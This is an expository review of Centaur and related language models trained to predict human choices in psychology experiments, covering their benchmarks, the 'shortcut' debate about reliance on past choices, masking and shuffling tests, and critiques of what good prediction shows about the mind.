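The black box normally needs a very large training dataset. For example, Oh and Gobet describe how Kuperwajs and colleagues trained networks on 82.8 million moves in the game 4-in-a-row and used them to find mistakes in a planning model that were not apparent from the raw data alone. Binz and colleagues wanted to show that Centaur could serve as the black box for a study with fewer than 100 participants. They chose the same rated-products experiment as Rmus and colleagues, which involves no learning from reward. Participants choose between two products after seeing whether each of four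 experts, who differ in reliability, rated each product positively or negatively.

The original study had considered three strategies, each of which adds up the positive ratings with fixed weights:

| Strategy | Weights, from the most to the least reliable expert |
|---|---|
| Weighted-additive | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 |
| Equal weighting | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Take-the-best | 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 |

With the take-the-best weights, the most reliable expert who rates the products differently decides the matter, whatever the less reliable ones think.

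Binz and colleagues first asked DeepSeek-R1, a language model trained to reason step by step, to explain the participants' choices. They picked one of its suggestions, that people choose the product with more positive ratings and break ties by following the most reliable expert. Written as a formula, this rule fitted better than the three original strategies. Its Akaike information criterion (AIC), which is twice the total NLL plus 2 for each parameter, was 181.7. Centaur's was much lower, at 72.5, so the rule left out a lot.

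Binz and colleagues then looked at the ten choices with the largest regret. In all ten, the person had picked the product that had fewer positive ratings but was liked by a more reliable expert. Under the rule, this should happen only through random slips, because the more reliable expert's rating matters only in a tie. They therefore replaced the either-or rule with a blend of take-the-best and equal weighting, in which a parameter σ between 0 and 1 sets the share of take-the-best. The AIC fell to 71.7, about the same as Centaur's.

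For example, suppose only the most reliable expert likes product A and only the two least reliable ones like B. Under the first rule, B wins by two ratings to one. Under the blend, A scores 1 and B scores 2 − 1.625σ, so someone with a σ above about 0.62 will favour A.

This is an impressive improvement for one extra parameter. The final model still needs a test on new people, because its AIC comes from the same participants whose choices suggested the change. However, a single parameter leaves little room for overfitting. The interpretation is less secure. Binz and colleagues conclude that people combine two heuristics rather than follow a weighted-additive strategy, but a blend of two weighted sums is itself a weighted sum. With σ at 0.8, the final model gives the experts weights of 1, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3.

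GeCCo found almost the same model for this experiment with a different method. Its program multiplies each expert's reliability by a discount that compounds from one expert to the next. A discount factor of 0.5 gives weights close to take-the-best, and one slightly above 1 makes them nearly equal. Both models therefore set the weights with one adjustable number. Binz and colleagues interpret that number as the balance between two strategies, while Rmus and colleagues interpret it as a discount. When the weights are so similar, we can't tell from people's choices which interpretation is right.

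The weights also don't measure what the person wants. Someone who gives the first expert's opinion the most weight probably trusts that expert most. The person presumably wants a good product, but the model doesn't include quality.

### Can a term in a program be called a value?

The discovered programs use many familiar names, such as "q-values" and "learning rate". These names are weak evidence about what the variables do, because the language model was trained on the literature and reproduces its vocabulary. In Castro Rivadeneira and colleagues' work on rats, prompts that described the dataset and suggested a reinforcement-learning framework led to better programs than uninformative prompts. Such prompts make the search more efficient, but they can also introduce the idea of a value into the programs.

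Rmus and colleagues tested GeCCo on choices from simulated players, whose true learning rules are known. For a delta-rule learner, GeCCo recovered the correct rule, including its separate learning rates for good and bad surprises. When the learner also tended to repeat its choices, GeCCo returned a model with decaying values instead of a repetition tendency. The two can look alike, since letting the unchosen option's value fade also favours repetition. Rmus and colleagues count this as a close match, which it may be for prediction. But it is a mistake for value inference, because it represents a habit unrelated to reward as a change in what an option is worth.

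A similar problem arises in the monkey task, where a new picture with an unknown chance of reward sometimes replaces a familiar one. Monkeys are drawn to the new picture. Earlier models gave it a high starting Q-value, as if novelty were a kind of reward. This bonus had to fade at the same rate as the effects of ordinary rewards, and the models underestimated how strongly the monkeys preferred new pictures at first. Eight of the nine simplified programs instead keep a separate novelty variable that fades at its own rate. This makes them easier to read, because it separates two influences on choice that the old Q-value mixed together. But it doesn't show whether monkeys enjoy novelty for its own sake or seek it because a new picture might have a high chance of reward.

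If several programs share a term, that is some evidence that the term is not an accident of the search. All nine programs for the monkeys make choices more random when the options have similar values, and all nine for the rats' two-stage task keep a separate value for each option. The details vary more, and only three of the six simpler two-stage programs decay old values in the same way. Each set of nine comes from three runs, each simplified to three levels, and the same language model wrote all the programs, so they are not independent. A shared term could come from the animals' behaviour or from the language model's tendency to write similar programs.

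Of the 58 programs that Kasenberg and colleagues evolved, 54 predicted the held-out half of the subjects significantly better than the hand-built models did. But they tested each program only on the task it came from, and the programs for different tasks have little in common. The one for people copies the last payoff, while those for flies use a delta rule whose learning rate depends on how often the fly has recently chosen an option. Kasenberg and colleagues suggest that such tasks may involve different learning processes, even though psychologists often use similar models for all of them. If so, a value read from a program for one task may not apply to another, even for the same person.

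## Can one language model predict choices across many experiments?

Each model described so far predicts choices in one kind of task. A network fitted to a two-armed bandit has no input for a gamble or a delayed payment, so researchers must build or train another model for every new experiment. Binz and colleagues wanted a single model for all of them, so they took a language model that could already read instructions and trained it further on the choices of 60,092 people in 160 experiments. The result was Centaur, the behavioural foundation model they later used to improve a theory of how people choose between rated products.

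### Writing experiments as text

The training data, called Psych-101, contain 10.7 million choices from bandits, gambles, memory tests, categorisation, planning and other tasks. Binz and colleagues transcribed each experiment by hand, using only those with public trial-by-trial data that they could put into words without losing much. Each transcript covers one participant's whole session. For a four-armed bandit, it looks roughly like this (the wording and payoffs here are invented):

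> There are four options, A, B, C and D. Each choice earns you some points. Try to collect as many as you can.
>
> You press C and get 41 points.
> You press A and get 77 points.
> You press A and get 70 points.
> You press …

In the real transcripts, double angle brackets surround each choice. To predict a choice, the model reads all the text before it and assigns a probability to every piece of text that could come next. The probability of "A" is the model's estimate of how likely this person is to choose option A, so researchers can score the model by NLL like any other choice model.

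A delta rule includes a separate term for the reward, r, whereas the transcript presents points as ordinary text. The model can still infer that people want points, because the instructions state the goal and the choices that follow usually fit it, but the format doesn't require the model to represent points as desirable.

Centaur starts from Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta with 70 billion parameters. Binz and colleagues left those parameters unchanged and added small trainable parts, called adapters, to its layers. A layer normally multiplies its input X by a matrix of weights W. With an adapter, its output is

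Y = XW + αXL₁L₂

where α sets how much the adapter contributes. L₁ has only eight columns and L₂ only eight rows, which is what it means for the adapter to have rank 8. If W has 8,000 rows and 8,000 columns, it contains 64 million weights, while L₁ and L₂ together contain 128,000. The adapters add 0.15% to the size of Llama, or about 100 million trainable numbers. That is small for a language model but more than a million times as many as in Ji-An and colleagues' tiny RNNs.

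Only the human responses counted towards the training loss. Centaur could use the instructions and payoffs as input but was not trained to predict them. Binz and colleagues trained it on the whole dataset once, which took about five days on one graphics processor. Longer training led to overfitting.

### Scores on familiar experiments

For the main test, Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on data from 90% of the participants in each experiment and predicted the choices of the rest. The average negative log-likelihood (NLL) was 0.44 for Centaur, 0.58 for Llama without the extra training, and 0.56 for a set of 14 classical and statistical models, each used for the experiments it suited. Centaur therefore typically gave a probability of about 0.64 to the response a person made, compared with about 0.56 for Llama and 0.57 for the classical models.

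Binz and colleagues report that Centaur beat the classical models in all but one experiment. The preprint of the same work, *Centaur* (2024), lists the scores separately. The table gives the negative log-likelihood (NLL) for some tasks and the score for guessing.

| Experiment | Centaur | Llama | Classical model | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drifting four-armed bandit | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 1.39 |
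| Two-armed bandit | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Two-stage task | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Probabilistic instrumental learning | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Horizon Task | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.69 |
| Gambles (choices13k) | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Smaller payment now or larger one later | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Deciding which trees to plant | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.69 |

Centaur has a large lead on the four-armed bandit and a tiny one on instrumental learning, but it trails on the Horizon Task. In the last row, the classical model oddly does much worse than a coin flip. A model that has learned anything useful about people should at least match guessing, so this result probably reflects the choice of classical model more than Centaur's performance.

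Some of the other classical models were also weak competitors. The same delta rule was used for seven kinds of task. It had separate learning rates for outcomes that were better or worse than expected, a bonus for repeating the last choice and another for options chosen often. Its values did not decay, although forgetting is a standard extension for drifting bandits. For several memory and reaction tasks, the model was a table of how often people gave each response when a particular response was correct.

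### New tasks and simulated players

Binz and colleagues next tested Centaur on experiments that were not in Psych-101. The first was a two-stage task with a new cover story. In the training data, participants sent spaceships to planets in search of treasure, but in the new experiment they flew on magic carpets. Centaur's NLL was 0.51, compared with 0.63 for Llama and 0.61 for a classical model that mixes model-free and model-based choice.

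The second new experiment was a three-armed bandit called Maggie's farm, which adds an option to the Horizon Task. Psych-101 has two-armed bandits and bandits with more than three arms, but no three-armed ones. Centaur scored 0.42, Llama 0.62 and the classical model 0.98. Binz and colleagues also deliberately left logical reasoning out of the training data. On a test of it, Centaur scored 1.65 and Llama 1.92, and there was no classical model for comparison.

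They also ran Centaur in open-loop simulation. On the Horizon Task it scored an average of 54.1 points, close to people's 52.8, and favoured the less familiar machine about as much as people did. On the two-stage task, some simulated players were purely model-free, some were purely model-based and others were in between, as in the human data. This range suggests that Centaur had learned more than average behaviour, which would have made the simulated players similar to one another.

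These checks compare summary statistics, such as total points, and different ways of playing can produce the same total. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) tested Centaur on reversal learning, the Horizon Task and a card-sorting test, and concluded that the model does not simulate people faithfully enough to stand in for participants.

Centaur's internal states also helped to predict brain activity in people doing a two-stage task. According to the preprint, they predicted activity in the nucleus accumbens better than Llama's states or a classical model did. An earlier study had found signals resembling reward prediction errors in that region, so Centaur may track something like expected reward. But its states contain far more numbers than a classical model has variables, which gives a regression more predictors to use. The predictions were also most accurate in the left motor cortex,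 and participants responded with their right hand, so some of the match may come from predicting which button they would press.

### How fair is the comparison with classical models?

Binz and colleagues fitted one set of parameters for each classical model to all the training participants and used it for every new person. Unlike these models, Centaur could use the earlier choices in the transcript to infer what sort of player it was predicting, so the comparison is uneven in the same way as for an RNN fitted to a whole population.

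Differences between people can produce a gap as large as the one between the average NLL of the classical models (0.56) and that of Centaur (0.44). Suppose half the people in a two-option task choose the better option 95% of the time and the other half 55% of the time. A model that has to treat them all alike does best by always giving the better option a 75% probability, which yields an average NLL of 0.56. A model that can distinguish the two groups scores 0.44, even though it describes how people learn no better than the first. Real people don't fall into two such neat groups, and Centaur needs some of a person's choices before it can adjust its predictions to that person.

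In the preprint, the researchers also had Centaur predict each choice about gambles and delayed payments separately, without the person's earlier responses. It then predicted about as well as the classical models, losing its lead of about 0.23 on each task. Centaur had learned mainly from choices presented with earlier responses, which may have put it at a disadvantage in this test. Even so, its lead on these tasks seems to depend on what it learns about the person during the session.

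The delayed payments show why. The classical model values an amount x after a delay t as

V = x / (1 + at)

where a measures impatience. With a single a for everyone, the model has to treat patient and impatient people alike. After ten answers, anybody reading the transcript could tell them apart. Oh and Gobet also point out that the experiment chose each new offer according to the person's previous answer, to home in on the amount at which they were indifferent. The sequence of offers itself therefore reveals how patient the person is. A classical model with a separate a for each person could use much of the same information.

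*Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* likewise attributes much of Centaur's advantage to dependencies between successive choices.

Individual differences probably explain only part of how Centaur compares with classical models on the learning tasks. They did not explain Eckstein and colleagues' key results on a four-armed bandit, so Centaur's lead on the drifting bandit may come partly from other factors that study identified, such as a longer memory for rewards. On the Horizon Task, Luo and colleagues found that giving each person their own parameters hardly changed the accuracy of a simple formula, so a model had little to gain by telling people apart. This is also the task where the classical model beat Centaur.

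A comparison with classical models fitted to each person would settle the matter. Rmus and colleagues' comparison and the product-rating study both come close, but they gave the advantage to the classical models instead, by fitting their parameters to the same choices used for scoring. A fairer test would fit the classical models to the first half of each person's session and compare their predictions with Centaur's on the second half.

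*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* compared Centaur with models designed for each of three tasks. Centaur predicted people's choices about as well as the specialised model on a bandit-type task. On card sorting, which Psych-101 does not include, the specialised model predicted and simulated people better than Centaur did.

The comparison with Llama avoids the problem because Llama received the same histories. Training on human choices lowered its NLL by 0.14, an improvement that doesn't depend on the classical models. But some of it may come from learning the format. A language model spreads its probability over all possible text, so its score worsens when it gives probability to responses that aren't among the options. This may be why Llama scored worse than guessing on the delayed payments, but it may also have predicted people's choices wrongly.

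The classical models faced a further difficulty in the transfer tests because they kept the parameters fitted to the most similar task in Psych-101. This did little harm on the magic carpet version, where the classical model scored 0.61, compared with 0.60 on the spaceship version. Centaur also transferred well, scoring 0.51 compared with 0.50, and kept its lead.

On Maggie's farm, the classical model used parameters fitted to the Horizon Task and did only slightly better than guessing, which would score 1.10. One possible reason is that a fitted inverse temperature depends on the size of the payoffs. With an inverse temperature of 0.1, a model chooses the better of two options 95% of the time when they differ by 30 points, but only 52% of the time when they differ by 1 point. If a new experiment uses smaller payoffs, the same parameters will predict almost random choices. Refitting the model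 to a few participants would probably fix this. The test shows that Centaur can adapt to a new task without refitting, which is useful, but it doesn't show that people on Maggie's farm learn in a way a delta rule can't describe.

### How large does the model need to be?

Oh and Gobet asked whether predicting these choices requires 70 billion parameters. They trained 14 models on Psych-101, ranging from 135 million to 14 billion parameters, and varied the rank of the adapters from 4 to 64. They averaged scores over 38 tasks, so their results are not directly comparable with the 0.44 above. On this measure, their run of Centaur scored 0.524.

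A model with 0.6 billion parameters matched Centaur when its adapters had a rank of 32 or more, and one with 1 billion did so at a rank of 64. At Centaur's own rank of 8, a model needed 3 billion parameters to match it. A small model can therefore make up for its size by having more trainable weights. Centaur was slightly easier to match than these results suggest, because it scored a little worse in Oh and Gobet's run than in the published results, and they stored their own models' weights at higher precision.

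Training on human choices helped about ten times as much as increasing model size. It improved the smallest model in one family from 0.731 to 0.528, a gain of 0.203, while moving up to a model with 14 billion parameters added only 0.019. Adding participants didn't help much either. Each time Oh and Gobet doubled the training data for the 14-billion-parameter model, the gain shrank, from 0.016 for the first doubling to 0.008 for the last.

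One explanation is that the models are close to the noise ceiling. Another is that they have reached the limit of this kind of training, in which case a different method would find more structure in the same choices. Oh and Gobet acknowledge that their results can't rule out the second explanation.

Model size mattered again in tests on 18 experiments from outside Psych-101. The table covers eight models with comparable designs, all with rank-16 adapters.

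| | Best of the eight models, NLL | Worst, NLL | Typical probability, best and worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments in Psych-101, new participants | 0.509 | 0.537 | 0.60 and 0.58 |
| New experiments | 0.788 | 1.033 | 0.45 and 0.36 |

On the new experiments, the largest model in each family was clearly the best. Only three of the 14 trained models beat a 14-billion-parameter language model that had received no training on human choices, although all 14 had beaten it on Psych-101. For a new kind of task, a small model trained on old experiments could therefore be worse than a larger one without that training.

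The models might transfer better if they were trained on more kinds of experiment. Oh and Gobet didn't test this. They varied the number of people in each experiment, but even their smallest training sets included all 160 experiments.

### Why a chatbot is a poor substitute

Developers make an assistant by training a base language model, which has learned to continue text, to follow instructions, reason step by step or handle images. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) tested whether this post-training makes a model better or worse at predicting what people do. They used Psych-201, a successor to Psych-101. Psych-201 contains 25.9 million responses from 208,021 participants and also records details such as age, nationality and questionnaire answers.

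In almost every comparison, the base model predicted people better than the assistant made from it. The difference, measured as Cohen's d (the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation), averaged 0.11 for models trained to follow instructions, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for models trained on images. These effects are small but growing. In the Qwen family, the effect of instruction training rose from 0.02 in the second generation to 0.16 in version 3.5, even though the base models kept getting better at predicting people.

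Assistants' most likely response matched the human one less often than the base model's did. Overconfidence alone would not cause this, because the options would still be ranked correctly. Post-training must also change which responses the models rank as most likely. The effect was largest in reasoning and language experiments. The researchers suggest that assistants learn to give correct answers, while people rely on rules of thumb and make predictable mistakes.

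Further training does not always make a model less like people. When Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on tasks in Psych-201 that it had not trained on, it predicted people's behavior better than its base model did (d = 0.28, standard error 0.10). Further training makes a model more like people when it rewards matching human choices and less like them when it rewards good answers.

They also put a short interview before each transcript, giving details such as the participant's age, gender, education and any clinical diagnosis. This made almost no difference, with effects between −0.02 and 0.02, even in experiments on development, where age is known to affect behaviour. This is possibly because the transcript already contains the person's earlier choices. After fifty trials of a bandit task, those choices are direct evidence of how the person explores, and their age may add very little.

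### Does a person's behaviour in one task help to predict another?

The other way to learn about someone is to observe their choices in other tasks. Psych-101 can't be used to study this, because it doesn't link the same person across experiments. *Cross-Centaur* (Asano, Suganuma and colleagues, 2026) therefore collected new data from 591 people, who made 261,551 choices. The 12 tasks fell into four categories: bandits, trade-offs involving risk or delay, tasks with a structure to learn (such as sorting objects into categories), and social tasks such as dividing money. Each person was assigned two categories and did all three tasks in each.

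They then trained Cross-Centaur, a language model with 8 billion parameters, to predict a person's choices in one task after reading what the same person had done in another. Before each prediction, the model also receives the person's earlier choices in the new task. The other task therefore helps only if it adds information those choices don't already provide, and it presumably helps most near the start, when few of those choices are available.

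The table gives the NLL for three versions of the same language model: with no further training, trained on Psych-101 as Centaur was, and trained on the new data. The second column shows whether the task the model had read about was in the same category as the task it was predicting.

| Task to predict | Category of the other task | No further training | Trained on Psych-101 | Cross-Centaur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
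| Bandit | Same | 0.902 | 0.847 | 0.799 |
| Bandit | Different | 0.865 | 0.828 | 0.787 |
| Trade-off | Same | 0.913 | 0.950 | 0.872 |
| Trade-off | Different | 0.754 | 0.802 | 0.720 |
| Structure | Same | 0.836 | 0.865 | 0.806 |
| Structure | Different | 0.834 | 0.875 | 0.809 |
| Social | Same | 1.160 | 1.171 | 1.127 |
| Social | Different | 1.208 | 1.204 | 1.160 |

Cross-Centaur has the best score in every row. It beats the version trained on Psych-101 by 0.04 to 0.08, so it typically gave a person's actual choice a probability 4% to 9% higher. Training on Psych-101 clearly helped only on the bandit tasks. It made predictions worse on the trade-off and structure tasks, which fits Oh and Gobet's finding that small models trained on old experiments often do badly on new ones.

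Cross-Centaur had trained on these 12 tasks and the other two versions had not, so it would probably have done better even without reading about the other task. Its scores alone therefore don't prove that anything about the person carried over. Asano and colleagues checked this by changing the prompts. They found that the improvement depended on giving the model the right person's behaviour, and that a description of the tasks was not enough. The model's internal states, they found, also contained information about how the person tended to behave in the task it was about to predict.

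The tendencies that carry over between tasks could be preferences or differences in attentiveness. Someone who avoids risky gambles may also avoid uncertain slot machines for the same reason, and a person who clicks carelessly in one task will probably do so in the next. Asano and colleagues removed the worst cases of carelessness, such as records with a median response time under 200 milliseconds, and paid bonuses for good performance. Milder carelessness would remain, and a model trained only to predict choices would use it just as it would use a dislike of risk.

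## Do these language models use the task, or only the pattern of past choices?

On gambles and delayed payments, Centaur lost its lead over classical models when it wasn't given the person's earlier choices. Critics suspect that it relies on those choices in other experiments too, and that it might predict nearly as well without information about the task. If so, it would be of little use for value inference, because we can't learn which rewards people want from a model that ignores rewards.

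### What past choices give away

Suppose someone playing a two-armed bandit repeats their previous choice 85% of the time. A model that always gives a repeat an 85% probability gets an average NLL of 0.42 without any information about payoffs, much better than the 0.69 for guessing. The person may still be responding to every payoff. People tend to stay with an option while it pays well, so repeated choices of one option are a sign that it has been paying well. A model can therefore capture some of the effects of reward from past choices alone.

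Oh and Gobet state the shortcut hypothesis precisely. They divide each transcript into instructions (I), stimuli (S, what the person sees before choosing, including on the current trial), feedback (F, such as points won) and choices (C). The strongest form of the hypothesis is

C_next ⊥ {I, S, F} | C_past

This means that once we know the past choices, the other three kinds of information don't help predict the next one. In a weaker form of this claim, the model also uses the layout of the transcript to locate the choice but ignores the content of the sentences about stimuli and feedback.

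### Taking the task out of the prompt

Xie and Zhu, in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, found that Centaur could beat the classical models even when its prompt contained no psychological task. On other tasks, it did poorly when they removed the choice history. They concluded that Centaur may have learned a shortcut that doesn't depend on the task. Their sample was only four experiments, by Oh and Gobet's count.

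Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, changed the prompts in three ways for the four tasks on which Centaur had captured human behaviour best. In one version, they deleted the instructions and kept the record of the session. In another, they replaced the instructions with an order to always output the character J after the brackets that open a choice. In the third, they deleted everything except the choices.

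Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the classical models did on all four tasks when it was given no instructions or the misleading instruction. In both conditions, it also beat Llama, the language model it was built from, on two of the tasks. When given only the past choices, it beat the classical models on two tasks. Liu and Ding concluded that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues and doesn't truly understand the instructions. However, all three changes made its predictions significantly worse on every task, so it must have been using some of the information they removed.

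The classical models are also easy to beat on these tasks. The table gives the published NLLs with the full prompt, as Oh and Gobet list them.

| Task | Centaur | Llama | Classical model | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit in which nearby options pay similar amounts | 1.83 | 2.45 | 2.76 | 3.40 |
| Judgment from several cues | 1.12 | 1.28 | 1.92 | 2.20 |
| Deciding which trees to plant | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.69 |
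| Multi-task reinforcement learning | 0.57 | 0.66 | 1.04 | 1.10 |

Guessing does better than the tree-planting model, and on multi-task reinforcement learning, Centaur could lose almost nine tenths of its advantage over guessing and still beat the competing model. Beating these models is therefore a poor measure of how much worse Centaur performed without the task in its prompt.

The two tests of the instructions have a further problem. In the tree-planting task, the transcript includes lines saying that the person pressed J, got 0 points, and would have got 50 by accepting the tree. Anyone could work out the aim of the game from a few such lines without instructions, and the misleading order doesn't remove them. The order also conflicts with the rest of the transcript, where participants soon press keys other than J. Centaur was trained to predict participants' choices, and a good predictor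 should disregard an order that participants evidently aren't following. Looking only at the first choice in each session, before any sign of disobedience, would better test whether Centaur follows instructions.

The result with choices alone is harder to dismiss. Past choices were enough to beat two of the classical models, though those models were weak. But a model that can do well without payoff information may still use it when it is available. Binz and colleagues had not responded to questions about these findings when Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* was published.

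### Masking what people saw and won

Oh and Gobet ran a larger test on eight of their own smaller models, but not on Centaur. The main results cover 27 experiments with a fixed set of possible responses. They removed the instructions, left only the choices, or masked the content by replacing each stimulus and outcome with a placeholder such as "a shape" or "some points" while keeping the transcript's layout.

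They measured how much of a model's advantage over guessing survived each change:

R = (ln k − NLL after the change) / (ln k − NLL with the full prompt)

Here k is the number of possible responses, so ln k is the score for guessing. Retention, R, is 1 if the model's score stays the same after the change and 0 if it is no better than guessing. In a two-option task, guessing scores 0.693. If a model scores 0.45 with the full prompt and 0.50 after a change, R is 0.193/0.243, or 0.79. If its score worsens to 0.75, R is −0.23 because the score is worse than guessing.

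| Prompt | Average retention |
|---|---|
| Full transcript | 1.00 |
| Instructions removed | 0.84 |
| Stimuli and feedback masked, with only a minimal instruction | −0.12 |
| Choices only, with the same minimal instruction | −0.26 |

Retention fell at each step for all eight models. Removing the instructions accounted for 12.5% of the total loss, masking the content for 75.7%, and removing the layout for 11.7%. Oh and Gobet conclude that neither form of the shortcut hypothesis holds. Like Liu and Ding, they found that models lose little without the instructions. They also found that success with choice history alone holds for Xie and Zhu's two sequential tasks, which are among the 27, but not on average.

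Not every experiment followed the average trend. Retention fell at every step in 18 of the 27 experiments. In five others, it rose only between prompts that already left the models at or below chance. The remaining four were genuine exceptions.

This is good evidence that the models use the content of the transcripts, but weaker evidence that they use rewards, because Oh and Gobet masked stimuli and feedback together. In one categorisation experiment, a person sees a small white triangle, assigns it to a category and learns the correct answer. After masking replaces the triangle with "a shape", nobody could predict which category the person will choose, even if they understood how feedback affects choices. The 75.7% combines losses from hiding the stimuli with losses from hiding the outcomes. Masking only the points in bandit tasks would separate the two.

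The negative retention values are also suspicious. A model that has lost all useful information should give each option the same probability and score exactly at chance. To score below chance, it has to give high probability to options that people didn't choose. One explanation is distribution shift, in which a model predicts poorly because its input differs from its training data. These models were trained on transcripts with actual payoffs, so a long series of wins of "some points" would be new to them. Part of the collapse may therefore come from the strange prompt rather than from the missing information. Removing the instructions also made the prompts unusual but reduced performance only a little, so unfamiliar text doesn't always cause a collapse, though masking changes the prompts much more.

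Success with a reduced prompt is easier to interpret than failure. If a model predicts well from choices alone, the choices must contain enough information to do so, but a model that fails may simply never have learned to extract that information without the rest of the transcript. The strongest form of the hypothesis is a claim about the data, so the direct test would be to train a new model on choices alone and compare it with one trained on full transcripts. The reduced prompts would match the new model's training data, so any remaining gap would measure what the task adds.

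### Shuffling the earlier trials

Oh and Gobet also tested whether the models' predictions depend on the order of earlier trials only when that order matters. For each choice being predicted, they shuffled the preceding trials 50 times and measured how much the predicted probabilities varied.

In one experiment, 768 people saw three objects at a time and picked the odd one out. The sets of objects were independent of one another and there was no feedback, so the order of earlier trials should not affect the prediction, and it had almost no effect. This counts against the idea that the model relies on streaks and alternations in every task, but a model that ignored all the earlier trials would give the same result.

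In the comparison task, 1,295 people chose between a smaller payment now and a larger one later. Shuffling did change the predictions for this task. Oh and Gobet count this as a success because each offer depended on the previous answer, so a faithful predictor should use the order.

This result is good for prediction but less encouraging for anyone who wants to know how patient people are. Shuffling keeps each answer together with its offer, so it would make no difference to a model that estimated a fixed level of impatience from those pairs and used it to predict the next answer. Since shuffling does make a difference, the models must also be using the sequence of offers, or reacting to sequences that the experiment could never have produced. Oh and Gobet accept that their models exploit statistical regularities, but argue that these regularities reflect the structure of the tasks. Here,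 part of that structure comes from the experiment rather than from the person's preferences.

The smaller models, at least, use more than past choices. But past choices account for much of the accuracy in some experiments, the instructions contribute little in most, and nobody has yet shown how much of the accuracy depends on rewards.

### When the model has to make the choices itself

A model that relies too heavily on past choices should do poorly in open-loop simulation, where the past choices are its own. In Binz and colleagues' own simulations, Centaur resembled people in total points and range of strategies. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, by Namazova and colleagues, tested whether Centaur also reproduces the effects that experimenters designed such tasks to measure.

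In a reversal-learning task, one option was rewarded on 80% of trials and the other on 20%, and the two swapped after trial 50. Centaur predicted the choices of simulated delta-rule players better than Llama did. But across 32 runs in which Centaur played the game itself, it responded only weakly to the swap. In some runs it chose the first option to the end, and in others it chose each option about half the time. Llama predicted less well, but its own play looked more like that of the delta-rule players.

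A model can predict choices well and still play badly. Suppose a person has chosen A many times in a row, and a model gives A a probability of 0.98. If the person then switches to B, the model's NLL on that trial is 3.9, which adds only 0.04 to its average over 100 trials. On the next trial, the switch is part of the model's input, so the model can adjust. When the model plays the game itself, its input includes a switch only if it makes one. If its probability of choosing A stays at 0.98, it has only an 18% chance of choosing B at least once in the next ten trials. The few choices that show whether a player has noticed the reversal therefore have little effect on the NLL, but the whole second half of the simulation depends on them.

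Namazova and colleagues tested Centaur on Horizon Task data from 31 people, and it again predicted their choices well. But when Centaur played the task itself, it did not reproduce the difference between people's choices in short and long games, or their shift towards the better machine as a long game went on. Comparing total points, as Binz and colleagues did, can easily miss this.

The third task was card sorting. Players must work out whether to match cards by colour, shape or number, and the rule changes without warning. Centaur was much more likely than people to keep following a rule after feedback that it was wrong, and to abandon a rule after feedback that it was right.

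These tests have limits. The comparison players in the reversal task were simulated, so Centaur's failure to adapt there is not a measured difference from people. The task also had only one reversal, while the similar task in Centaur's training data had several. The missing effects in the Horizon Task are the most informative result because that task, unlike card sorting, was not new to Centaur.

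Schlegelmilch and Dome (2026), in *Snake Oil or Panacea?*, show that average accuracy can hide a wrong effect even without open-loop simulation. They gave descriptions of Horizon Task games to a small language model, not Centaur, and used its internal numbers as predictors in a regression. The regression's accuracy was 0.717 on choices it was not fitted to, but it greatly exaggerated the difference between short and long games. When they excluded games with certain numbers of choices left from the training data, its predictions for those games got worse. Randomly chosen test data would not have revealed this, because nearly every test game has a close match in the training data.

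### Is good prediction evidence about the mind?

Better scores would not answer some critics' objections to Centaur. In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Bowers, Puebla and colleagues (2025) argue that Binz and colleagues did not test Centaur severely enough, and that it lacks the most basic limits of human cognition. They found that it behaves implausibly after simple changes to an experiment. They also say it's unclear what psychologists would learn from Centaur even if it behaved like a person in those cases.

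*Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind. Others are skeptical* (O'Grady, 2025) reports critics' complaint that Centaur can recall far more digits than people can and respond with superhuman reaction times. A likely cause, identified in *Not Even Wrong* (Orr, Cranford and colleagues, 2025), is that the whole transcript stays available to the model, which gives it a practically unlimited working memory. Yet Centaur predicts people's answers in a digit-recall experiment much better than the classical model does (an NLL of 0.55 compared with 0.94), so it has learned when people tend to forget even though it does not forget the digits itself.

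Reaction times raise a similar problem. In some transcripts, Centaur predicts a person's reaction time in milliseconds, but it generates that number as text, and the number is unrelated to how long the model takes to answer. Orr and colleagues add that nobody has given people the text versions of these experiments. Participants saw colours on a screen under time pressure, whereas Centaur gets a written report that "colour1" appeared, so the two may not be doing the same task.

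Orr and colleagues mainly object that Centaur seems to rule out too little. No serious theory of memory allows memories to become easier to recall as time passes, or longer lists to be easier to remember than short ones, but they expect that Centaur could learn either pattern from suitable data. They also argue that if its predictions were no better than chance, the fault could lie in the training data, the fine-tuning method, the architecture or any of 70 billion parameters, and none of these corresponds to a claim about the mind that the failure could refute. This objection applies much less to hybrid models. Eckstein and colleagues could tell which assumption about people had failed, because relaxing the delta rule barely helped and adding a memory helped a lot.

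In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) use the term "ascription fallacy" for inferring from human-like output that a system works as people do. They tested this inference on the two-stage task, using other language models that had no special training on the task and received only retrieved information about its structure. These models fitted people's behaviour about as well as Centaur reportedly did, and some of the differences were not statistically significant. If systems with such different training reach similar scores, we can't use the scores to determine which of them, if any, works as people do.

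Similar doubts apply to the finding that Centaur's internal states help to predict brain activity. Da Pelo and colleagues report high alignment with brain activity for models without Centaur's special training. Schlegelmilch and Dome reanalysed brain recordings from a choice task using text that gave only the trial number, such as "This is trial 1", and no information about choices or rewards. The median correlation with held-out activity was still about 0.6. Brain signals change gradually over a session, so a trial's number helps to predict its activity if the neighbouring trials are in the training data. When they tested the method outside the range of activity it had trained on, the correlation fell to zero.

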